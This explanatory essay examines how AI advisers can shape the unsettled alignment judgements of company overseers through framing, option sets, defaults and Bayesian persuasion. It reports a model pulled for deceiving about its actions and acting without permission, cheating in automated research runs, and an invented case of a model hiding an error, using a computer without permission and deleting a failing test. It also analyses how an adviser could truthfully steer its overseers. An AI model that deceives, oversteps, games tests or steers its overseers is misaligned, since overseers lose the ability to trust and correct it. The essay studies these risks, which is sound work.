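# How AI advisers shape overseers' unsettled views on alignment

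## Who are the overseers, and which alignment questions have they not settled?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems aim at what people intend. At the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, particular people decide how to train those systems, where to use them and when to hold them back. Some of the information and advice they rely on now comes from AI systems. This is a problem even if the AI is honest and means well, because these people have no settled view on many alignment questions, and the advice may help form the wishes that the AI is supposed to serve.

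An *overseer* is a person or body with authority over an AI system's training, use or research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 lists the gatekeepers for training runs as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto a run. A government agency that could stop training would also be an overseer, but an outside evaluator who could only inspect and publish would not.

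The *adviser* is the AI system that informs and counsels the overseers. The role already exists in a modest form. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviewed the company's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from Anthropic's own models and includes Claude's review.

*Intent alignment* is the property of an AI that is trying to do what its overseers want, whether or not it succeeds. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment in this sense concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or morality. An aligned AI could be too stupid to carry out its instructions, or could faithfully help a swindler. *Corrigibility* is a related disposition to keep overseers informed, in control and able to correct the AI. An *alignment question* is a question about what an AI should aim at, how to make it aim at that, or what evidence of success is enough.

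"Trying to do what someone wants" seems to presuppose that the person wants something definite. Often the person does. An overseer who asks an AI to fix a program wants the program to run, and can easily tell whether it does. But an overseer might ask whether a new model is safe enough to work alone without ever having formed an opinion about how safe that is. An adviser trying to serve the overseer's wishes may find that the overseer doesn't have any on this question yet. Corrigibility does not obviously solve this problem, because an adviser that keeps people informed must still choose what to tell them and how to word it.

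### Questions without agreed answers

The clearest unsettled question is how much evidence makes a system safe to trust. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for judging whether an AI is ready to do alignment research, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would look like. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, observes that people also disagree about which existing work in the field is any good. He is fairly hopeful about what he calls empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and is corrected by experiments. He worries more about conceptual work, because it is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

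Overseers also haven't agreed on how to rank the risks. A test of readiness might look for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and confident false statements, or for deliberate deception and scheming, in which an AI conceals its aims while working towards them. Test designers have to choose between these because time and staff are limited, and a test built for one kind of fault may be little help in detecting another.

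Overseers have also not settled when to stop, or for how long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Any extension therefore depends on how much progress Anthropic considers enough, which is itself an alignment question.

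The most open question is what an AI should value. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI states its core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and gives this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Many would agree with that belief but might disagree about what counts as empowerment, or about how much medical progress to give up for the sake of control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as deferring partly to "informed democratic choices" on whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement.

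### Facts, values and tolerable risk

Some alignment questions are factual, such as how often a model deceives its users, or whether it would behave differently if it knew that nobody was testing it. These questions have answers, even if they are hard to find. Other questions concern values or tolerable risk, and more data alone will not answer them. Two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

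Most real decisions depend on both evidence and a judgement about what is acceptable, and the vocabulary reflects this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a tool that AI developers have borrowed from older safety-critical industries, as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. Whether a system is safe is at least partly a matter of evidence, but whether it is acceptably safe also depends on what somebody is prepared to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no unacceptable risk, which still requires a judgement about what is acceptable. One claim in Anthropic's risk report is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. That harm can be estimated, at least in principle, but whether the estimate counts as low depends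 on the standard used.

| Decision | What evidence could settle | What is left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the testing sufficient? | How often the tests miss a fault | How large a chance of a missed fault to accept |
| Which risk comes first? | How likely and how damaging each risk is | Whether preventing a rare catastrophe matters more than preventing many small harms |
| Should training pause? | Which flaws remain and how long repairs would take | How much delay a gain in safety is worth |
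| What should the AI value? | What a training method makes the AI do | Which aims should guide it, and whose |

OpenAI faced such a mixture in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would press on with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the article at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found that the model had got worse, but it still had to decide whether the model was too much worse to release. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not fully explain that decision. OpenAI had been willing to release GPT-6 Astra with whatever amount of deception it showed, so the limit on what OpenAI would accept lay somewhere between the two models.

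Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. He wants the law to require risk assessments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who decides whether those assessments are good enough.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, AI systems took part in alignment research and the laboratories had no firm rules to apply, which made these questions more important.

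In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave part of their alignment research to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. They chose ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five automated researchers read the literature, then proposed and tested training methods to raise the small model's score on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt allowed about 30 minutes of training, with up to 48 hours in all. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen.

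Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favours the automated methods because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the humans could not revise an idea after seeing its results, and the automated score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. They read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems find many promising methods, and people refine them. Laboratories will probably be tempted by the price difference, since an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour and a human one is paid $150.

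The humans doing this work make value judgements that are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores by a geometric mean, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. An ordinary average would have let a large gain on one benchmark make up for a loss on another. Which rule is better depends partly on what one wants from a repair. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 automated research runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. That was enough for the experiment, but an overseer deciding whether such systems could work with less checking would still need to know whether 2.4% is a lot.

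There are signs that AI is being used more widely. According to 卜, OpenAI's new guidelines include using AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments, so that models do not learn to cheat in them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list in which Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin cites the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of tasks. That figure covers AI development in general, not only alignment.

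In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Calvin says the new version drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to its risk report, Anthropic had also updated two of the policy's thresholds by August, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

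OpenAI, by contrast, added a requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also require a colleague to write a dissenting report against each safety case. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and OpenAI expects to keep revising them.

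Companies can have good reason to revise their commitments on AI risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature knowledge of AI risk could take decades to reach, and that companies should meanwhile publish rough commitments and improve them as they learn. He may well be right. But an overseer with an unsettled view then can't simply look up the answer in those commitments, because overseers are still writing them and may ask an AI to help.

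### The safety board

Suppose a developer's safety board must decide whether a model may do alignment research with less human checking than before. Real companies face similar decisions. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that during Anthropic's 14-day wait, a new model may still do safety and security research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

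In the invented case, the model misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 trials. Its predecessor misbehaved in 30 of 1,000. If the board approves, the model will carry out 10,000 tasks a day. An AI adviser prepares the briefing, and could truthfully open it in any of these ways:

- "99.7% of trials were clean"
- "a tenfold improvement"
- "30 incidents a day at 10,000 tasks a day"

All three lines rest on the same test results. The model failed 3 times in 1,000, a rate of 0.3%, so it succeeded 99.7% of the time. That rate is a tenth of the predecessor's 3%, and 0.3% of 10,000 is 30. The lines are not quite interchangeable, however. The second line alone does not show how often the model fails, because a fall from 300 failures in 1,000 to 30 would also be a tenfold improvement. The third assumes that the model will behave at work as it did in the trials. At the predecessor's rate, its figure would have been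 300 a day.

Three incidents are too few for the board to estimate the true rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%, or roughly 6 to 90 incidents a day. Further trials would narrow that range, but the board would still have to decide how many incidents to tolerate.

If the members had agreed beforehand to accept no more than ten incidents a day, the opening line would hardly matter. They would ask for the missing numbers, work out the expected 30 and refuse. With a limit of fifty, they would do the same sum and approve, perhaps after asking for more trials. But this board has no limit in mind, because its members have never had to think about how many incidents are tolerable, and whichever line they read first may suggest a way of thinking about it. The adviser has no hidden aim and favours neither approval nor refusal. It would write the briefing that best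 serves what the board wants, but the board doesn't want anything definite.

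## How does honest advice shape a view that is still forming?

The members of the safety board will probably work out how many incidents they can tolerate while they read the briefing and discuss it. Psychologists call a preference that someone forms while answering a question, rather than recalling it, a *constructed preference*. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic expects people to construct preferences when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a career or a surgical treatment. Deciding how closely to check an AI's research fits that description. Slovic and two colleagues had earlier argued that people who survey the public about the value of clean air or wetlands should think of themselves as architects building a defensible answer rather than archaeologists uncovering one. An adviser that asks the board what it wants may also be helping to build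 the answer.

### Preferences made on the spot

Some of the earliest evidence came from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students saw pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

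Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference doesn't explain this, since 65% of the students never rated a preference as "slight". Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downwards, so a big prize pulls the price up. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the odds. In a later version with real money, one student chose a near-certain bet all three times but asked more for the other bet each time. He told Lichtenstein in an interview that he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

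This effect has replicated well, partly because economists tried hard to get rid of it. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of the patrons who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other. According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott then listed thirteen possible flaws in the work, corrected for them, and still found the reversals. Other economists raised the stakes, or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, and got much the same result. The reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A safety board has little of this, since it may face a given question only once and may learn years later, or never, that it chose badly.

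### From the opening line to the vote

*Framing* is the choice among accurate descriptions of the same facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 people read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. The second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

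Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, cite a similar finding about surgery. Patients are much more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, and doctors are susceptible too. So expertise in the subject doesn't seem to protect people much.

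Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and feel losses more strongly. The safety board's briefing can supply that point. Members who read "a tenfold improvement" may start from the old model's 300 incidents a day, so the drop to 30 looks like a gain of 270. If they read "30 incidents a day" instead, they may start from zero and see all 30 as losses. The comparison with the disease problem is inexact because the two descriptions of the disease programmes were equivalent, while the board's opening lines carry slightly different information.

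A subtler kind of framing presents a partial reduction in risk as complete protection against part of it. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases. An adviser could likewise describe a safeguard as eliminating one of two equally common types of incident, or as halving the total number. Both descriptions would be true, but the first would probably win more votes.

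*Selection and emphasis* determine which facts the board thinks about at all. Suppose that in one of the three failures the model hid an error in its report, in another it used a computer without permission, and in the third it deleted a test it could not pass. A one-page briefing may have room to describe only one of these properly. Members who read about the hidden error are likely to discuss honesty, and members who read about the computer are likely to discuss security. Even if the adviser puts all three in an appendix, its choice of which one to describe in the briefing largely determines what the board discusses. This fits well with a view of choice that Slovic describes, in which people decide by looking for reasons, and the context brings some reasons to mind more readily than others.

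The order of the briefing matters for a related reason. If people start from one number and adjust, as the students apparently did when pricing bets, the first number they read may influence the limit they choose. A member who first sees "30 incidents a day" might ask whether 20 would be better, while one who first sees the predecessor's 300 might think 50 sounds strict. Sunstein (2024) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, noting that television stations with low numbers attract viewers more easily than those with numbers in the hundreds, even though changing channel takes almost no effort.

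The *option set* is the adviser's selection of which choices to present and which to leave out. If the briefing offers only refusal or approval at 10,000 tasks a day, a member who would tolerate five incidents a day will refuse. The same member might have accepted approval at 1,000 tasks a day, which would mean about three incidents, if the adviser had offered it. Adding an option can also change how people see the existing ones. In experiments on asymmetric dominance, people choose between two options that are each better in one respect. When the experimenter adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them but not the other, few people choose it, but the option that beats it becomes more popular.

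Tversky and Kahneman changed people's choices even more sharply by listing combinations. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Some 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3% did the opposite. The researchers then did the addition and showed both combinations to 86 other people as single bets:

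- a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
- a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

All 86 chose the bet with the better figures, a combination hardly anyone had put together unaided. The new list plainly helped here, because an adviser that never changed the set of options would have left most people with the worse bet. Good advice therefore does not always leave choices as they were.

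A *default* is what happens if nobody acts. Sunstein and Thaler describe how American employers got far more workers into a retirement savings plan by enrolling them unless they opted out than by requiring them to sign up. The adviser's draft resolution might say that human checks continue until the board votes to reduce them, or that checks are reduced on Monday unless a member objects. The board has the same powers under either draft, but if it hesitates, the checks will probably continue under the first and be reduced under the second.

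*Vocabulary* affects what the board can decide. The briefing calls the three failures "incidents", so the board looks for a limit on incidents. If the adviser had separated "evading oversight" from "ordinary mistakes", the board could have tolerated fifty ordinary mistakes but no evasions, a position its members might not have thought of without those terms. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on a long tradition in philosophy and psychology which holds that tools, including words, direct attention towards some features of a situation and away from others. This general theory is weaker evidence for the effect of vocabulary than the experiments are for the effect of framing. Teaching someone a useful distinction also normally helps them.

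An adviser that simply asks the board what it wants still affects the answer through the questions it chooses. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues argue that people who have to choose favour whichever feature seems most important, because it is easy to justify, whereas filling in a figure forces people to weigh one feature against the other.

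The adviser could therefore ask, "Would you rather have fewer incidents or faster research?" and learn that the board puts safety first. If it instead asked how many weeks of delay the board would accept for one fewer incident a day, it might learn that the board wants to continue the research without delay, and both answers would be sincere.

Finally, an adviser's agreement may make a tentative view firmer. A board member says that perhaps twenty incidents a day would be all right. The adviser replies that twenty is reasonable, and its next draft refers to "the board's limit of twenty". Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. That research is about people's own choices, so applying it to an adviser's encouragement is an extrapolation.

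There is also evidence that such changes don't last. Simon (2008) found that preferences which shifted during a decision had returned to their starting point after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. People seem to construct a preference to serve the decision in front of them, without binding themselves later. This is less reassuring for a board than for a shopper, who can choose differently next time. The board writes its limit into the minutes and other people start to rely on it, so the limit may stay in force after the members' enthusiasm for twenty has faded.

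### How much room honesty leaves

Most of these effects depend on some weakness in human judgement, but an honest adviser can sway even a perfectly rational board. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation to a rational judge, but who decides what to investigate. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to a board that funds alignment research.

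Suppose the board funds a research direction only if it is at least 50% likely to work, and begins by thinking that any given direction has a 30% chance. The adviser wants as much funding as possible. It designs a study that always passes a direction that would work, and passes one that would not work with probability 3/7. Of 100 directions, 30 would work and all 30 pass. Another 70 would not work, and 30 of those pass as well. The board sees 60 passes, half of which deserve funding. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a direction works, given a pass, is

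0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just meets the threshold, so the board funds all 60. It would have funded none without a study and 30 with a study that always revealed the truth. Without making any false reports, the adviser has doubled the funding that a perfect study would have produced, even though the board knows how the study works and why the adviser designed it that way.

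The trick works because a rational board's beliefs after the study only have to match its original beliefs on average. The board now gives 60 directions a 50% chance and 40 directions no chance, which averages out to the original 30%. The adviser loses nothing by making the board certain that 40 directions are hopeless, because the board would have refused those anyway. This lets the adviser bring as many of the other directions as possible up to the threshold.

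The board gains nothing from this. It decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, funding 30 good directions and refusing 40 bad ones. It would also have been right 70 times if it had ignored the study and refused everything. A perfect study would have made it right every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on several assumptions. The adviser has its own aim, fully controls the study, and reports the outcome truthfully. The board starts with the same beliefs as the adviser, updates them correctly, and says yes when it is indifferent between yes and no. The board would do better if it could gather even a little more evidence after a pass. The result also depends on the decision being yes or no. In another of their examples, a politician can set a policy anywhere on a scale, and the lobbyist does best by commissioning either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely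 the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the facts.

Most importantly, the adviser in the model cannot change what the board wants, so the funding threshold stays at 50%. An unsettled board might adopt any of several thresholds, and the adviser's framing may influence which one. The arithmetic extends easily to other thresholds, since the largest share of directions the adviser can get funded is the starting belief divided by the threshold.

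| Board's threshold | Share of bad directions the study can pass | Share of all directions funded | Share funded after a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 30% |

An adviser that could persuade the board to lower its threshold from 60% to 40% would raise the share of directions funded from half to three-quarters. At 30%, a direction would need no study to be funded. The last column is the same at every threshold because a perfect study leaves the board certain either way. An unsettled threshold is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is in alignment research.

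Intent alignment does not remove the problem. An adviser that wanted only what the board wanted would have no reason to slip bad directions past it, and would choose a perfect study if one were available and free. But real studies produce errors, and somebody has to decide whether a test should err towards passing bad directions or failing good ones. A board with a threshold has at least partly answered that question. If the board has no threshold, the adviser has to guess what it would accept, design the study accordingly, and then present results that may lead the board to accept that guess. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can make the adviser's best study less informative, because less information is then enough to get the decision it wants.

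### Is neutral advice available?

Sunstein and Thaler, a legal scholar and an economist, argue that some influence is unavoidable. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. People who dislike paternalism would favour the last option, which is also roughly the aim of intent alignment in AI. But if customers' choices depend on the arrangement, there may be no independent choice for the director to copy.

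*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices* reports that critics of steering accept that every cafeteria must arrange its food somehow, but deny that this justifies designing the arrangement to change what people choose. *The Power to Nudge* tries to answer a related objection, that a government with far-reaching power to steer choices would hold power over its citizens that they cannot control. It argues that transparency and democratic control can prevent this. An AI adviser that steered its own overseers would raise the same worry more strongly, because the overseers are supposed to be controlling the adviser.

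The critics are right that unavoidable influence does not by itself justify deliberate steering. Some dish has to come first, but the cafeteria director need not choose it for its effect on what people eat. Similarly, an adviser has to open a briefing with something, but could always open with the most recent result, whichever way that pushes the vote. To justify steering, Sunstein and Thaler must also assume that the director has a fair idea of what is good for her customers. That assumption is plausible for fruit and retirement savings, but much less so for alignment questions, where what would be good is often in dispute.

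The critics' distinction is less helpful to a capable adviser, however. A director who hasn't noticed that the order of the food affects what people choose can arrange it innocently. An adviser that can predict how each opening line will affect the vote can't be innocent in this way. If it follows a most-recent-first rule while knowing that the rule favours approval this time, it isn't aiming at approval, but it is knowingly letting the rule produce approval. And if the adviser chose the rule itself, it might have steered the board when it chose. So an adviser can't avoid influencing the board, but it can avoid directing it, at least if someone else fixes the rule in advance.

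An adviser can't avoid influencing the decision by staying silent, because silence leaves it to the default and to whatever the members happened to read that morning. In the funding example, the board would then fund nothing, including the 30 directions that would work, and an adviser that knew this and said nothing would have affected the outcome as surely as one that spoke.

Random order has more merit than Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example suggests. It stops the adviser from choosing an order to suit an aim, and the effects of different orders should roughly cancel out over many briefings. But each board reads only one order, so a board that decides once doesn't benefit from this averaging. Randomising also can't add a missing option, such as 1,000 tasks a day, to a list that contains only "approve" and "refuse".

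Even an adviser who presents everything out of respect for the overseers' judgment can shape their views. Under a model of shared decision-making in medicine, the doctor supplies information and counsel, and the patient has the main responsibility for the choice. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's objection that if patients construct their preferences while the doctor informs them, the doctor is helping to build those preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this. The safety board's adviser could hand over the records of all 1,000 trials, but the members would have time to read only a few. They would probably start at the top of the pile or ask for a summary.

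## How far do framing and AI advice move people's views?

Some of the best evidence about the effect of wording comes from surveys of AI researchers. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked them to predict when machines will outdo people, and their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Experiments with AI advisers mostly involve members of the public, but they measure the adviser's effect more directly.

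### Researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts asks some researchers when to expect *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about *full automation of labour*, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Researchers have repeatedly placed full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence. It should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance.

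| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for tasks, and both dates for 2024, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026. Korzekwa and co-authors give the dates for occupations in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 date for occupations follows from the 122-year forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

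Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers saw an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved 19 years earlier, to 2042. In the 2024 survey, asking about full automation of occupations instead of tasks gave a date 56 years later, 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it. Different researchers answered each question, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. An adviser could accurately give the safety board either date, and a board that heard only about 2042 would probably feel more hurried.

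AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, as its essay *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains. Half of the respondents estimate how likely a milestone is by a given year, and the other half name the year by which it will reach a given probability. In a similar survey from 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence in 10, 20 or 50 years, or said how many years it would take to become 10% likely. Someone with a settled forecast would give matching answers, so if they think there is a 10% chance within 15 years, they should also say it will take 15 years to become 10% likely. The AI Impacts essay advises against quoting only the median year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

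These surveys probably miss many of the people closest to the overseers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited authors from six leading venues, about 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

Some answers about AI are steadier. In the same survey, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18.2% when those answers were pooled with answers to two other versions of the question, so the other two must together have averaged close to the same figure, though one could have been higher and the other lower.

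Views on this risk also seem hard to change through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, arranged long structured discussions between people who disagreed about AI risk, and their views moved little. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that estimates from domain experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, differ about tenfold. Participants in such discussions have probably already heard the other side's main arguments. The safety board is newer to its question, so its views may be easier to change.

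### Advisers that only try to help

The most relevant experiments for an intent-aligned adviser are those in which nobody told the AI to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals drawn from 65 on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The models had only minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner in these conversations, which lasted ten minutes on average. The remaining participants, a control group, chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after their conversation.

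About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating moved by 0.94 points on ordinary political questions and by 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages overstate the AI's effect because they count any difference between a person's two ratings, in either direction. Someone who rates a proposal 6, chats about travel, and then rates it 7 has also moved by a point. Hewitt and colleagues found that the policy conversations shifted views significantly more than the travel conversations, so random variation doesn't fully explain the changes.

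The larger movement on chatbots suggests, but doesn't establish, that people are easier to persuade about AI than about taxes. More than half of the proposals concerned matters such as how human-like a chatbot should be and which perspectives it should offer. These are fairly close to the question of what an AI should value, and most people have probably thought about them less than about taxes. But weakly held opinions also vary more from one moment to the next without any advice, which could explain some of the larger movement in the raw figures.

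The six models had similar effects on participants' opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 below the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found the conversation. An adviser may therefore still influence an overseer who finds it dull.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports perhaps the most worrying result for unsettled views. In one experiment, 853 people answered questions that had right or wrong answers, with the option to suspend judgement. Without advice or money at stake, they suspended judgement about 35% of the time. When AI advice appeared automatically, they did so about 1% of the time. Paying them for accuracy raised this only to 7%, although it also made them more willing to override the advice. People remained reluctant to say "I don't know" even when the advice was wrong.

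A board member who would otherwise have admitted to not knowing how many incidents to tolerate might therefore name a number once the adviser suggests one. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment's questions had correct answers and the board's question may not. People might also defer less to an AI about values than about facts. Still, an overseer who stops saying "I don't know" no longer lets colleagues know that the question is open.

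*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, in which AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had made predictions that were too pessimistic. An adviser that calls a member's tentative limit of twenty reasonable might still do more to change it than to entrench it, provided the adviser also brings in new facts.

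Some decisions barely respond to advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people gave. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers, which leaves roughly 140 decision-makers in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. People may also know fairly well how generous they want to be.

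### Advisers with instructions to persuade

AI models can move opinion much further when someone instructs them to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

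Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The best performers from an online persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. The AI moved it by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

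The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two long sessions studying the AI that beat them. Its instructions were to persuade by providing information, and a good briefing also supplies many relevant facts quickly. Advice may therefore be hard to separate from persuasion, because a thorough adviser and a persuasive one might write much the same briefing.

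Knowing about an issue gives people a little protection against AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points at the 75th. Because these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, they don't directly measure how far the AI moved informed people, but they do show that its advantage remains substantial with an informed audience.

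In the last of the four experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. ChatGPT-5.5 had no such success when it discussed donations without instructions to persuade. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, but the two experiments also differed in their charities, participants and procedures.

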